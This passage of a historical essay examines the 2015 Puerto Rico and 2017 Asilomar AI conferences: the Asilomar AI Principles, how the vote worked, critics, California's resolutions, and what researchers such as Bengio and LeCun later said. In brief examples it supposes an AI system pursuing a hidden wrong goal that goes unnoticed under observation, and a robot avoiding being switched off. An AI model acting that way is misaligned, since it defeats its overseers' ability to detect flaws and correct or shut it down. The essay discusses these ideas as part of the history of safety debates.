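| | 14. Shared Benefit | Benefits for as many people as possible |
| | 15. Shared Prosperity | Broad sharing of the wealth AI creates |
| | 16. Human Control | Human choice about whether and how to delegate decisions |
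| | 17. Non-subversion | Respect for civic processes from whoever controls advanced AI |
| | 18. AI Arms Race | No arms race in lethal autonomous weapons |
| Longer-term | 19. Capability Caution | No strong assumptions about upper limits on AI |
| | 20. Importance | Care and resources to match a possibly profound change |
| | 21. Risks | Planning in proportion to expected impact, especially for existential risks |
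| | 22. Recursive Self-Improvement | Strict controls on systems designed to improve or copy themselves rapidly |
| | 23. Common Good | Superintelligence only for all humanity and for widely shared ideals |

Nearly all the principles use "should". Only three use the firmer "must": Liberty and Privacy, Risks, and Recursive Self-Improvement. The last two are about the risk theorists' subjects, which gives some support to Max Tegmark's boast that the principles had teeth. But no principle names anyone who would enforce it, or defines a term such as "strict" or "beneficial".

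Anthony Aguirre, one of FLI's founders, thought vagueness was useful at this early stage. He told Gizmodo that he hoped people would interpret the first principle "in many ways", as long as developers thought about the consequences of their tools as well as how to make them stronger and faster.

### Value Alignment and the longer-term principles

FLI listed Value Alignment under ethics and values, alongside privacy and human dignity, although risk theorists saw it as the central technical problem. The principle applies to "highly autonomous" systems and covers their goals as well as their behaviour. Suppose a hospital uses an AI system to assign beds, and the system's real goal is to keep the beds full. This causes no problems in a busy winter, when a sick person is waiting for every bed, but in a quiet summer the system starts delaying discharges. The hospital could have watched the system's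 behaviour all winter without noticing that its goal was wrong.

The hardest part is the requirement that alignment be "assured" throughout the system's operation. This means showing beforehand that the system will keep behaving well even if it keeps learning, which nobody could do for a large trained network in 2017.

AI researchers supported this principle because they recognised the worry about autonomous machines in their own work. Anca Dragan, a roboticist at Berkeley, told FLI that robots would not revolt but would "just try to optimize whatever we tell them to do", so people had to tell them the right thing. Francesca Rossi called this the principle closest to her heart, but thought it should also cover systems that work closely with a person who makes the final decision, such as a doctor.

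Lin was less satisfied. He told Gizmodo that people at Asilomar had talked a lot about alignment and hardly at all about the values themselves. A system perfectly aligned with bad values could be a weapon. He thought technologists were understandably uncomfortable with the question of which values were right. The next principle, Human Values, names a few ideals but offers no way to choose between them when they conflict.

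The longer-term principles are less bold than they look. Under Capability Caution, people should avoid strong assumptions about the upper limits of AI because there is no consensus about how capable it might become. The principle includes no matching warning against confident predictions that superintelligence is coming, but a researcher who gives superintelligence a 5 percent chance can still accept the principle without changing her mind about anything.

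The Importance principle is worded as a possibility. It states that advanced AI could be a profound change in the history of life on Earth, and that if so it deserves care and resources in proportion. FLI quoted it in its 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI development.

The Risks principle depends on "expected impact", which usually means the size of a harm multiplied by its probability. Lin pointed out that very large harms can dominate this calculation. With his figure of a 0.000001 percent chance, or one in a hundred million, that AI will kill everyone, the expected loss among the 8 billion people alive is 80 lives, and a modest safety budget would be proportionate. If someone also counts 10 million billion possible future people (an invented figure), the expected loss rises to 100 million lives. Two people could therefore both sign the principle and disagree about the right budget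 by a factor of more than a million.

The Recursive Self-Improvement principle requires strict controls on systems designed to improve or copy themselves in a way that could make them much better or more numerous very quickly. It is conditional, so a sceptic who thinks that nobody will ever build such a system can still support it. The word "designed" would leave out a system that began to do this by accident. Still, the AAAI panel had doubted in 2009 that an intelligence explosion would happen at all, and eight years later a similar group of established researchers endorsed safety measures against something very like it.

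The Common Good principle has the clearest origin. In *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom had proposed a "common good principle", under which superintelligence should be "developed only for the benefit of all of humanity" and in the service of widely shared ethical ideals. FLI's principle has the same name and nearly the same wording, but adds a phrase ruling out a single state or organisation as the beneficiary. Whoever suggested it at FLI or Asilomar, AI researchers signed a principle that originated with a risk theorist.

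### What a 90 percent threshold lets through

An invented example shows how the vote could produce a text like this. Suppose 100 people vote on the sentence "AI will probably surpass people at almost everything within fifty years", and 15 of them doubt that superintelligence will ever exist. If those 15 vote against the sentence and the other 85 vote for it, it fails.

Then the group votes on Capability Caution. Twelve of the sceptics think superintelligence is very unlikely but aren't certain that it is impossible, so they vote in favour. The other three are certain that it is impossible and vote against. The principle passes with 97 votes.

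A newspaper reader who sees 97 percent support for a sentence about the unknown limits of AI, under the heading "Longer-term Issues", could easily conclude that 97 percent of the experts expect superintelligence, even though nobody has changed their mind.

If 15 of 100 voters were sceptics, the threshold meant that no principle could pass unless at least five of them accepted it. If all 156 people on Conn's list voted at Asilomar, 16 votes against were enough to block a principle. About 50 of the guests were AI researchers, so a third of them could have blocked any principle. The 20 or so risk theorists would have had to vote almost unanimously to do the same. AI researchers therefore had a strong veto over the final text, though a veto gives less control than writing the first draft.

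The same arithmetic explains why the list has no order of priority. The theorists and a few sympathisers could have voted down a proposal to rank jobs and privacy above human extinction, and the sceptics could have voted down the opposite ranking. Both sides could accept a list that included all these concerns without ranking them.

### What people thought they were signing

Dan Weld, an AI researcher at the University of Washington with a grant from the Future of Life Institute (FLI), noticed that the list did not rank the principles by priority. In FLI's *Dan Weld Interview*, he said he was "a little bit torn" about signing. He disliked the wording of many principles and thought some were much more important than others, but he called their overall spirit "right-on" and wanted the effort to move forward.

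Weld agreed with Capability Caution because, as a scientist, he opposed unjustified assumptions about anything. But it bothered him because it seemed to him to imply that AI was about to become superhuman and that people needed to worry about this now, a belief he had heard from a number of people at the meeting. He called that belief a distraction from job losses and from terrorists who might misuse AI. He also endorsed the Risks principle ("How could I disagree?") but remained uneasy about its premise.

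Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, signed the Capability Caution principle for nearly the opposite reason to Weld's. Cryptographers design for the worst case, and he thought AI safety researchers should likewise assume that AI will become as capable as possible and prepare for it. Weld and Yampolskiy both count as supporters of the principle, but they agreed about very little beyond its wording.

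FLI deserves some credit for publishing Weld's objection in the post that announced the procedure. But it shortened the quotation, and its cuts included his remark that a number of guests held the belief he was complaining about.

Weld had "really nothing against" what Bostrom and Stuart Russell were talking about and was glad that some people worked on it. But he thought a machine's danger depended more on what it could do in the world than on how intelligent it was. He pointed out that a fairly stupid trading program had lost the firm Knight Capital $440 million in 45 minutes, while AlphaGo, DeepMind's much cleverer Go program, could not hurt anyone. He also wanted more discussion of machine learning systems that explain themselves. A doctor who gets a treatment recommendation from a machine needs to ask why, and so does anyone checking whether a robot has correctly worked out what people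 want.

That last example joins an engineer's problem to a theorist's. Weld was already thinking about explanation as a way to check alignment, even though he thought the meeting had spent too much time on distant risks. He objected to the arms race principle on more practical grounds, because each side in a race can blame the other and nobody in particular was responsible for acting on the principle.

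Alexander thought most of the principles were "generic platitudes", such as the idea that everyone should benefit from AI, and found it hilarious to watch brilliant people debate them. That would explain the 90 percent support, but it makes it harder to explain why people came close to blows. The guests were probably arguing about what the principles implied, as Weld was, and about which concerns would appear to have expert backing once the list was public.

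Alexander also thought the conference as a whole had created common knowledge that everyone valued alignment research, "in a way not entirely constrained by whether any such agreement actually existed". Common knowledge means that everybody knows something, knows that everybody else knows it, and so on. A young researcher who privately thinks alignment is worth studying may keep quiet because she expects colleagues to laugh. If she sees hundreds of respected names under the Value Alignment principle, she may feel free to say so and work on it, even if many of those people signed mainly for the principles on privacy.

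Lin saw another difficulty, describing the meeting to Gizmodo as "a standard-setting exercise in a field that has no cohesive identity". Doctors, lawyers and architects need training and a licence, so their professions can set a code and punish people who break it. AI, he told Conn, is a "Frankenstein-stitching" of programmers, statisticians, roboticists and others, and anyone with a computer can join in. He still thought norms could shape behaviour without the force of law, but warned that "we're going to be in for a rough ride" if they were the main line of defence.

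### The 1975 precedent

FLI's choice of Asilomar recalled the 1975 meeting there, where molecular biologists discussed recombinant DNA. Blue and Hogan argue that the 2017 conference compares poorly with it.

In 1972 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, and his colleagues proposed to insert genetic material from a monkey virus into a virus that infects *E. coli*, a bacterium found in the human gut. Other scientists worried about what might happen if such organisms escaped. In 1974 a committee under Berg called for a voluntary moratorium on this kind of research, the first in the history of molecular biology. In February 1975 about 140 scientists met at Asilomar, with a handful of lawyers and journalists, to work out how to lift the moratorium.

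They agreed that research could go ahead if physical and biological barriers contained the new organisms. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health turned these conditions into guidelines for the research it funded.

That last step gave the biologists' rules their force, because a laboratory that ignored them could lose its funding. FLI had no comparable power in 2017, because the most advanced AI research was taking place in companies that paid for it themselves. The biologists also had a narrower task. Berg later attributed their success to a focus on plausible risks that technical experts could do something about. The Asilomar AI Principles cover a wider range of subjects, from court decisions to superintelligence.

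Even the biologists' 1975 meeting had critics, who objected that scientists had reduced a public question to one of laboratory safety and expected everyone else to accept their answer. In 2000 many of the original organisers returned for a third Asilomar meeting, this time with philosophers, historians, lawyers and officials. They concluded that the 1975 model no longer suited biotechnology, because opinions had become too polarised for consensus, promises of containment had failed to reassure people about genetically modified food, and commercial interests had undermined scientists' claim to govern themselves.

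Berg wrote in 2008 that publicly funded scientists should work with the public on rules as early as possible. He warned that once corporate scientists dominate a field, "it will simply be too late". By that standard it was already late for AI in 2017, when Google owned DeepMind and LeCun, one of the conference's main speakers, worked for Facebook.

### Longtermism, the public and industry

Blue and Hogan argue that the Asilomar AI process promoted longtermism, kept the public out, and strengthened industry's control over the rules for AI. Their paper contains some factual mistakes, including its figure of over 1,000 participants for a meeting of about 150, but their arguments still need an answer.

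On longtermism, Blue and Hogan argue that FLI used the principles to win legitimacy for a concern with the distant future and to draw attention away from harms that automated systems were already causing. The text partly supports their argument, since it mentions existential risk and superintelligence, and one principle comes almost directly from Bostrom. But 18 of the 23 principles are outside the longer-term group, and most of those apply to systems that existed in 2017. Blue and Hogan also claim that the principles assume AI will develop superintelligence. The agreement threshold would probably have excluded any such claim, and the final text instead warns against ruling that possibility out.

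Their reading of the programme is less fair. They say much of the conference concerned "ways to circumvent regulation", but the law session they quote was about updating legal systems to keep pace with AI.

The critics are more persuasive about what the principles leave out. The words "bias" and "discrimination" do not appear, although researchers and journalists had already documented both in automated systems. Personal Privacy covers only the data people generate, so someone could control the photographs they post online but have no say over a credit score a company has calculated about them. Research Goal's contrast between "undirected" and "beneficial" intelligence is muddled too, since undirected research can prove useful and people can carefully direct AI towards something harmful.

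The complaint about public involvement is much older than Blue and Hogan's paper. Within weeks of the conference, Jack Stilgoe and Andrew Maynard, academics who study how societies govern new technology, called in the Guardian for "messy, democratic discussions" about the future of AI. They did not think experts could settle it among themselves. Conn's caption to the group photograph includes an Andrew Maynard, so one of the meeting's first public critics had probably attended it.

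Other attendees could also speak for outsiders. Anthony Romero, head of the American Civil Liberties Union, sat on the policy panel with Steve Goose of Human Rights Watch. Goose had helped bring about the 1997 treaty banning antipersonnel landmines and had co-founded the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, according to the participants' booklet that Conn helped FLI publish. Kate Crawford, a Microsoft researcher who studied discrimination by algorithms and had co-chaired a 2016 White House symposium on AI's near-term effects, spoke on the law panel.

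Meredith Whittaker, who founded the AI Now Institute with Crawford later in 2017, is in the group photograph, although Blue and Hogan list her among the critics who were "conspicuously absent". They are right about the other five people they name, including Timnit Gebru, Joy Buolamwini and Safiya Noble. They also mention the Distributed AI Research Institute, but Gebru did not found it until 2021.

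FLI did invite critics and campaigners, but only two of each. Together they made up less than 3 percent of the guests, far below the 10 percent needed to block a principle. Their attendance also doesn't show that they agreed with the principles. FLI's *State of California Endorses Asilomar AI Principles* (2018) includes Romero in a short list of notable signatories, but not Goose, Crawford or Whittaker.

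None of them formally represented the public either. FLI opened a moderated online forum, *Discussion About the Asilomar AI Principles*, where anyone could comment on each principle, but only after the guests had voted. Aguirre told Gizmodo that FLI hoped to involve a very diverse group while grounding the process in the knowledge of people who understood the systems. That is a reasonable defence of asking AI researchers whether a machine can explain its decisions, but a poor one for letting them decide how to share the wealth that machines create, because a truck driver has as much right to vote on that question as a computer scientist.

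Blue and Hogan overstate industry's involvement when they claim that everyone behind the conference had a financial interest in AI. Four of the seven members of the organising committee were primarily academics, and the sponsors included a university research centre and a grantmaking charity. But the other three members worked for Microsoft, Google and IBM, and another sponsor, Elon Musk, had co-founded OpenAI.

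The text was also easy for companies to accept. It contains no call for regulation, licences, outside inspection or penalties. The Responsibility principle calls designers and builders "stakeholders" in the moral implications of their work, a word normally used for people who have an interest in a decision rather than those who must answer for it. The 90 percent rule may help explain this too, because the many company employees and investors at the conference could easily have blocked anything stricter. Race Avoidance is the principle most likely to put a company at a disadvantage.

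### Signatures and resolutions

Soon after the conference, Gizmodo reported that nearly 2,300 people had endorsed the principles, 880 of them AI or robotics researchers. FLI's website now gives a total of 5,720. The California Legislature's *23 Asilomar AI Principles* (2023) lists 1,797 researchers and 3,923 others, which add up to the same total, so the count has apparently not changed since June 2023. The researchers' share has fallen from 38 to 31 percent. FLI blurred the distinction between researchers and other signatories in 2018, when it named a dozen or so well-known signatories and described the remaining 3,800 as "other AI researchers and experts", although anyone could add a name on the website.

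California's legislature is the most prominent official supporter of the principles. Kevin Kiley, a member of the State Assembly, introduced a resolution on 5 April 2018 to support them as guiding values for AI development and policy. Open States' *ACR 215* (2018) records that the Assembly adopted it on 25 June and the Senate on 30 August, by 39 votes to 0. The Secretary of State filed it on 7 September. The resolution expresses the legislature's opinion and is not binding.

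The reasons Kiley gave for supporting the principles relied on the reputations of the people behind them. He told Techwire that leading AI researchers had created the principles, that the heads of AI at Facebook, Google and Apple had signed them, and that Musk and Stephen Hawking had endorsed them. He may have had other reasons, but a legislator with no background in AI had little else to judge them by, and the famous names gave his colleagues a safe reason to vote yes.

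In June 2023 another Assembly member, Josh Hoover, introduced an almost identical resolution. The Assembly adopted it by 74 votes to 0 on 14 August. According to Open States' *ACR 96* (2023), the Senate sent it to the Judiciary Committee nine days later, and no further action followed. *California ACR 96 Asilomar AI Principles 2023* (2023), an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws, lists the resolution as enacted on 30 November 2024. This is almost certainly a mistake, because the two-year legislative session ended on that date and the resolution probably lapsed.

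The legislature's staff do not seem to have read the principles very closely. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *ACR 96* (2023), an analysis written for members before the vote, says the measure "does not speak specifically to the existential threat" in a recent warning from AI company leaders. Yet the analysis reproduces the Risks principle, which names existential risks. It also presents the principles as putting people's wellbeing ahead of corporate profits, although none of them mentions profits. No organisation had registered support or opposition.

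This suggests that legislators took the principles for a general statement of good intentions. If FLI hoped to win official recognition for existential risk, it succeeded on paper in 2018, but perhaps few of the people voting noticed.

### The principles among other AI ethics codes

FLI calls the principles one of the most influential sets of their kind. They came out near the start of a rapid increase in such guidelines. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, reviewed the world's guidelines on ethical AI. According to a summary in the *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)* (2022), they found 84 documents, 88 percent of which were released after 2016.

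Scholars have also paid attention to the Asilomar principles. *Linking Artificial Intelligence Principles* (2018) lists them first among 27 proposals, and Hagendorff compared them with other major guidelines in *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019). According to *Developing Future Human-Centered Smart Cities* (2020), the philosopher Paula Boddington gave them special attention in her work on codes of ethics for AI. Boddington had received one of FLI's 2015 grants to study such codes, so her work is not quite independent evidence of scholarly interest.

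Being early and well known did not necessarily make the Asilomar principles influential. Jobin and her colleagues found no principle common to all 84 documents, though many converged on transparency, fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility and privacy. In the Berkman Klein Center's *Can AI Be Virtuous* (2020), Jessica Fjeld, who led another large comparison at Harvard, also remarked on the convergence around general themes. Blue and Hogan cite her study when they claim that the Asilomar principles set the agenda for later codes. The convergence doesn't show that, because FLI had compiled its own list from earlier reports, and the people who wrote later codes could have read the same reports.

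A better test is whether the later codes included the ideas that set the Asilomar principles apart. They seem mostly to have left out the longer-term principles. *AI Ethics and Ordoliberalism 2.0* (2023) lists the eight themes that Fjeld's team found and how often they appeared. Fairness and non-discrimination appeared in every document, though the Asilomar text never mentions discrimination by name. Privacy and accountability appeared in 97 percent, transparency in 94 percent, safety and security in 81 percent, and human control of technology in 69 percent. The other two themes were professional responsibility and the promotion of human values. Superintelligence, self-improving machines and existential risk are not among the eight, or among the five themes on which Jobin and her colleagues found convergence.

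There is also little sign that such codes change what engineers do. The literature review *Ethics of AI* (2021) cites studies that found existing guidelines neither effective nor adopted in practice. This finding concerns AI ethics codes in general, and there was hardly anything for a principle such as Recursive Self-Improvement to apply to when the studies were done.

In April 2026 more than 100 experts met at Asilomar to discuss AI in nuclear and biological security. Berke, Herzog and colleagues (2026) published a new set of principles based on those discussions, again under the Asilomar name, in *The Asilomar Principles for Governing AI Applications in Nuclear and Biological Security*. This time the conference secretariat adopted the text in its own name.

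## What participants said the meetings changed

Signatures and votes show what people were willing to endorse, but not whether the meetings changed anyone's mind. Almost the only evidence of that is what participants said afterwards, and most of them had a cause, a grant or a reputation to protect.

### Soares after Puerto Rico

In his July 2015 post for MIRI, Nate Soares called the mood in Puerto Rico "electric" and said he thought the conference was the turning point for the subject. He had expected objections to the idea that superintelligent machines are a serious risk, but found "a rapidly-formed consensus that many challenges lie ahead" and a shared wish to work on them.

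The claim that many challenges lie ahead is much weaker than the one Soares had come to defend, and even a researcher who worries only about driverless cars can agree with it. Bart Selman, who also attended, told Popular Science within two weeks that superintelligence was not a major worry for researchers like him. Soares may have mistaken agreement with the weaker claim for agreement with his own view.

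He also had reason to write cheerfully, because MIRI had just won its FLI grants and its summer fundraiser began the next day. He gave long-time donors some of the credit by telling them that much of the momentum probably went back to early summits and blogs.

A month earlier, Soares had been less sure. Answering questions on the Effective Altruism Forum, he called FLI's conference "wonderful", but said his expectations for the next five years ranged from "that was a nice fad while it lasted" to billions of dollars for the field. When someone asked whether anyone outside MIRI was working directly on friendly AI, he said many people soon would be, if the term covered any long-term safety research that might prove useful. If it meant a theoretical understanding of highly reliable agents, he answered "not to my knowledge, no".

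Five months after the Puerto Rico conference, the head of MIRI expected many newcomers to AI safety but knew of nobody else working on the problem MIRI cared about most. I trust this answer more than the July post because it didn't make MIRI look influential, though he might have wanted donors to think MIRI was irreplaceable.

### The organisers and a funder

FLI made a larger claim in its review of 2015, where Conn wrote that relatively few AI researchers had been thinking about safety before the conference, but that by the end "essentially everyone had signed the open letter". The claim about signatures is plausible for the guests, because CSER counted just over 70 on the day FLI released the letter, and about 80 people had attended.

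But the comparison is between AI researchers in general and the people at one meeting, some of whom had worried about AI for years. Someone could also easily sign a mild letter without thinking about safety.

The Future of Life Institute's *The AI Wars* (2015) similarly says that few researchers were worried at the start of the year, "but that all changed quickly". It lists the growing popularity of Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, the conference, two open letters, Elon Musk's donation and many articles quoting famous people. With so many possible causes in one year, it is hard to tell how much the conference changed by itself.

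Open Philanthropy, whose staff had attended, was more careful. In 2016 it explained why it was giving FLI another $100,000, this time for general support. It wrote that the conference had drawn in prominent people who had shown no earlier concern about AI safety. It did not name them, but said that many "seemed" to take the issue more seriously afterwards.

Open Philanthropy was justifying a grant, and FLI's staff read the page before publication, so neither had much reason to play the conference down. But the page was more than an advertisement, since Open Philanthropy also expressed doubts about FLI's news service and its nuclear weapons campaign. It credited FLI with bringing "attention and credibility" to the risks of AI, which is close to saying that FLI's contribution was legitimacy, and it wondered whether other causes need the same thing.

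### The postdoc and the professor

Scott Alexander had less at stake than the organisers. He had no research career in AI and had told FLI he was unqualified to attend. But he was sympathetic, and thought Bostrom had long been right that people should study AI risk early.

In Slate Star Codex, a month after Asilomar, he called the conference partly "a coming-out party" for the subject. Guests especially liked a talk that urged researchers to break the taboo around it. The speaker described a postdoc who studied AI safety in secret so that his professor wouldn't find out. He later learned that the professor was studying it in secret too, so that nobody else would find out. (The story is at least second-hand, and Alexander names neither the speaker nor the two researchers.)

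The professor and the postdoc were both already interested, but each thought that the other, or their colleagues, would disapprove. For both to relax, they needed common knowledge of their shared interest. If the professor had found the postdoc's notes and kept quiet, he would have known about the postdoc's interest, but the postdoc would still have been hiding it.

A private conversation can make agreement common knowledge between two people, but 150 guests make more than 11,000 pairs, too many to arrange a conversation for each. A talk in front of everyone is much more efficient. When the audience applauds, the agreement becomes common knowledge without anyone having to learn anything new about AI.

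Polite applause is just as convincing as sincere applause. Suppose 90 of the 150 guests think alignment research is valuable and the other 60 clap to be polite. Everyone hears the whole room clapping and concludes that nearly everyone agrees. People who had overestimated how many colleagues disapproved would then overestimate how many approve. Alexander had allowed for this possibility.

A panel on the second day had a similar effect. Metz (2018) reported in *Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and the Feud Over Killer Robots* that a moderator asked nine people whether superintelligence was possible. Each said yes until the microphone reached Musk, who said no as a joke. The audience laughed because everybody knew what Musk thought and expected the others to know it too.

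The yeses are less impressive than they sound, because Demis Hassabis was the only deep learning specialist among the nine, and a person can think superintelligence is possible but not expect it for 300 years.

There is some evidence that the change in manners lasted. Allan Dafoe told Metz in 2018 that people could now discuss the dangers of AI without seeming "lost in science fiction". Dafoe ran a programme on AI governance at FHI, so he was well placed to notice, but he also stood to benefit from the subject being respectable.

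### AI researchers after Puerto Rico

AI researchers' statements from early 2015 are cooler than Soares's. Tom Dietterich, then president of AAAI, attended the Puerto Rico meeting and signed the letter. Three weeks later, in *Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, Dietterich and Horvitz (2015) mentioned the fear that superintelligent systems might threaten humanity and remarked that new technologies naturally "generate new anxieties".

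In *How To Create an Intelligence Explosion*, which he may have written before the conference, Dietterich (2015) also objected to comparing AI to a nuclear chain reaction. He wrote that the comparison suggested researchers were working with "a kind of Smartonium" that would explode if anyone put enough of it in one place, and he called this an inaccurate picture of the risks. But he did not dismiss the idea of an intelligence explosion altogether, since the essay's full title also refers to how to prevent one.

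By October, in a recorded interview accompanying Communications of the ACM's *Rise of Concerns about AI*, Dietterich was saying that the big challenge was making systems robust to "unknown unknowns", such as a patient with a new disease. This was the subject of his FLI grant, so he had a reason to emphasise it. As AAAI's president, he also had a reason to defend the field against frightening headlines. Even so, the year seems to have left him more enthusiastic about safety research, with much the same doubts about the theorists' favourite scenario.

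The founders of Vicarious may not have changed much either. Both were among the first to sign the letter, and one of them, Dileep George, had spoken in Puerto Rico. Yet at the end of January, Popular Science's *Bill Gates Fears A.I., But A.I. Researchers Know Better* (2015) reported that the company was doing nothing about superintelligence. The magazine first contacted its interviewees for a different article, so some of their answers could predate the conference. The article's writer was also openly hostile to the subject.

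Selman's views are easier to trace because he spoke at length after both meetings. In January 2015 he told Popular Science why he doubted that a machine could make itself vastly more intelligent just by using more resources. For many problems, the work grows exponentially with the size of the problem. If a program has to try every combination of yes-or-no choices in a design, each extra choice doubles the work, so a computer a thousand times faster can handle only about ten more choices. He thought "a few people" could study whether runaway AI was feasible in principle.

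Two years later, in *Bart Selman Interview* (Conn, 2017), he sounded more positive, saying there was "much more agreement" about safety than in Puerto Rico and calling the progress dramatic. He was "quite certain" that the risk of catastrophe was above zero. But he still thought the work was for "the subcommunity" and not for every researcher, which is close to "a few people". By his account, the biggest change was that more of his colleagues agreed the subject mattered.

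Selman had helped organise both conferences, received an FLI grant, and become a research adviser to MIRI in 2015, so he had reason to speak well of the project. Yet when Conn asked about value alignment, he said AI researchers had not worried about it much before and that Stuart Russell was "probably the first one" to bring it to the forefront. He did not mention Bostrom or Eliezer Yudkowsky in that answer. Russell may have done more than anyone else to explain the problem to AI researchers, or they may have listened only once a famous AI professor explained it. Soares had credited blogs and early summits, so each man gave much of the credit to his own side.

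### Interviews after Asilomar

FLI interviewed many of its Asilomar guests and published their answers, which are the best record of what AI researchers thought at the time. The record is not neutral, because FLI had also hosted the conference. One of its standard questions was why the guest had signed the principles, so people who had refused to sign were unlikely to appear.

Stefano Ermon of Stanford, a grant recipient, liked the technical workshop best. He was already convinced of the danger and wanted problems to work on, which he apparently found there. He told FLI in *Stefano Ermon Interview* (Conn, 2017) that he had seen "a lot of really concrete research problems that people can start working on".

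Anca Dragan of Berkeley wanted AI researchers to take part in the argument as well as the research. She said in *Anca Dragan Interview* (Conn, 2017) that otherwise the conversation would be left to people who were "well-intentioned, but unfamiliar with how the technology actually works". She didn't name them, but she was fairly clearly claiming that the people who build AI should have more say.

She also described the problem that worried the theorists as a mistake in her own field's definitions. AI researchers had defined an agent as something that maximises a known utility function, but people are bad at writing one down. She said robotics had already had the same problem, because the standard definition of how a robot should move left people out. In her view, an agent should be uncertain about its objective and treat what people do and say as evidence about it. Dragan helped lead Russell's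 centre at Berkeley, which was built around this idea, so she probably held most of this view before the conference.

Dan Weld, a professor who had received a grant from the Future of Life Institute, told the institute that he had wanted to make a point at the meeting but "never really found the right time". He expected computers to become superhuman at particular tasks, such as driving or reading X-rays, long before anyone built a general intelligence, and he thought this would cause serious problems of its own.

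One missed chance to speak is consistent with participants having agreed less than they seemed to. It doesn't show that anyone was suppressing dissent, because people often leave conferences without saying everything they meant to.

### LeCun and other dissenters

Yann LeCun's record is useful because he took part in nearly everything and still disagreed. Metz reported that in November 2014 LeCun was at a dinner where Mark Zuckerberg and Facebook colleagues tried and failed to persuade Musk that he was wrong about AI. LeCun signed the open letter soon afterwards. In January 2016 he organised a symposium in New York on the future of AI, and Max Tegmark wrote an enthusiastic report on it for the Future of Life Institute. A year later LeCun spoke at Asilomar.

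Three months after Asilomar, Yann LeCun still thought human-level AI was decades away. *Facebook AI Chief Yann LeCun Says Machines Are Decades Away* (Castellanos, 2017) quoted him as saying that researchers were "certainly far from superhuman AI". In June 2023 he called the idea of an existential threat from AI "preposterously ridiculous", according to *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity* (Taylor, 2023).

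LeCun gave his reasons in a half-joking Facebook post, which Muehlhauser reproduced. He wrote that a robot takeover would need "a conjunction of many stupid engineering mistakes", like building a car with a 1,000-horsepower engine, no brakes and no way to turn it off. If a disaster needs five independent mistakes, and engineers make each one 10 percent of the time, the chance of all five is 1 in 100,000.

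LeCun had argued that machines would have no instinct for self-preservation unless somebody built it in. In a passage reproduced in *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, Russell called this "simply and mathematically false". He repeated the theorists' argument that a robot sent to fetch coffee would have a reason to avoid being switched off, because it couldn't fetch the coffee if it were off. He added, with some exasperation, that people had explained this to LeCun "in very simple terms".

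LeCun and Russell had attended the same conference, signed the same 2015 letter and heard each other's arguments, but they still disagreed about the theorists' most basic claim. The main question was whether a dangerous machine would take five independent blunders or would follow from one ordinary way of specifying goals. Even if it took five, they may not be independent, because a company in a hurry could make them all for the same reason.

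LeCun certainly had interests at stake. He ran Facebook's AI laboratory in 2017, and by 2026 he was executive chairman of the AI company Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs (LeCun and Manyika 2026, *Learning Abstractions*). But Hassabis also ran a company's laboratory and drew a different conclusion. He told Metz in 2018 that he found both Musk's and Zuckerberg's views extreme, and that researchers should use "the downtime, when things are calm" to prepare. Hassabis probably had not changed his mind at either conference, since DeepMind's founders had taken the risk seriously from the start.

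Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, was another dissenter. He had signed the 2015 letter and sat on a panel at Asilomar. In March 2018, just over a year after Asilomar, he spent three minutes on stage at a private conference in Palm Springs attacking Sam Harris's warnings about superintelligence. Metz quotes him as saying that among AI scientists the case for worrying about it now was "very much a fringe argument". At least on superintelligence, he was denying the agreement that had supposedly formed at the meetings.

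### Bengio before and after ChatGPT

Yoshua Bengio is the most informative witness because he was a pioneer of deep learning, spoke at Asilomar, and has described his views before, just after and long after the conference.

MIT Technology Review introduced its 2016 interview with Yoshua Bengio, *Will Machines Eliminate Us?*, by saying that people who feared dangerously intelligent machines misunderstood the state of computer science. The magazine may have put this more bluntly than he would have. In an online discussion, *Yoshua Bengio on AI progress, hype and risks*, a commenter called Vika replied that Bengio and LeCun thought advanced AI was far off but approved of people thinking about long-term safety.

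Conn interviewed Bengio within two weeks of Asilomar (*Yoshua Bengio Interview*, Conn, 2017). When she suggested that he hadn't been thinking about AI safety quite as much before the conference, he answered, "True." This was a leading question from his host, but he had already volunteered that the discussions of safe AI left "a strong impression" and had given him ideas. He found Russell's proposals inspiring, and he expected his group's deep learning work to bring "a very different color" to the problem of human values.

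Bengio also said that the safety community was "not a community I really knew before". He had signed the open letter two years earlier, in 2015, and *AI Magazine* listed him among its first signatories. That one of the letter's most prominent signatories hardly knew the people working on safety is good evidence that deep learning's leaders were mostly lending their reputations to the effort in 2015.

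By 2017 he was doing so deliberately. He did not agree with every word of the Asilomar principles, but he thought they were close to his own views, and he signed because AI researchers "have some authority that we should be using". He also worried about people misusing AI, which he felt the conference had neglected.

By his own account, Bengio, a leading deep learning researcher, did not begin to take AI risk seriously at Asilomar. In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, he wrote in 2023 that he had gone on "looking the other way". He read a draft of Russell's 2019 book, *Human Compatible*, and followed the argument intellectually but not emotionally. He was glad that some people studied AI safety and content to carry on with his own research. Human-level AI seemed decades or centuries away.

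ChatGPT changed his mind. He first looked for its failures, then grew more impressed, and within months he had revised his estimate for human-level AI to between 5 and 20 years, with 90 percent confidence. The essay does not mention Puerto Rico or Asilomar. Selman had similarly attributed the change of mood before 2015 to machines that had just begun to see and hear. In both cases, working systems seem to have persuaded researchers more than arguments did.

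Bengio (2025) later put it more harshly in *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, saying he had known some of the arguments from books and conversations but "didn't take it seriously" until he thought about his children and grandchild. In an interview with Fortune (2026), he blamed motivated cognition, the habit of shutting out thoughts that threaten one's self-image.

Bengio may remember this story as more clear-cut than it was. He now campaigns on AI risk, and saying that he once ignored the danger puts him in a good position to persuade colleagues who still do. At least one of his other accounts fits the story less well. In *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, he said he had been interested in the topic "for about a decade", although he may have meant the social effects of AI in general.

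I trust the 2017 interview more on how he felt leaving Asilomar and the later accounts more on how long that feeling lasted. I think the conference made him curious and introduced him to people and ideas, especially Russell's, but did not convince him that the danger was close. He did not change his main research direction for another six years.

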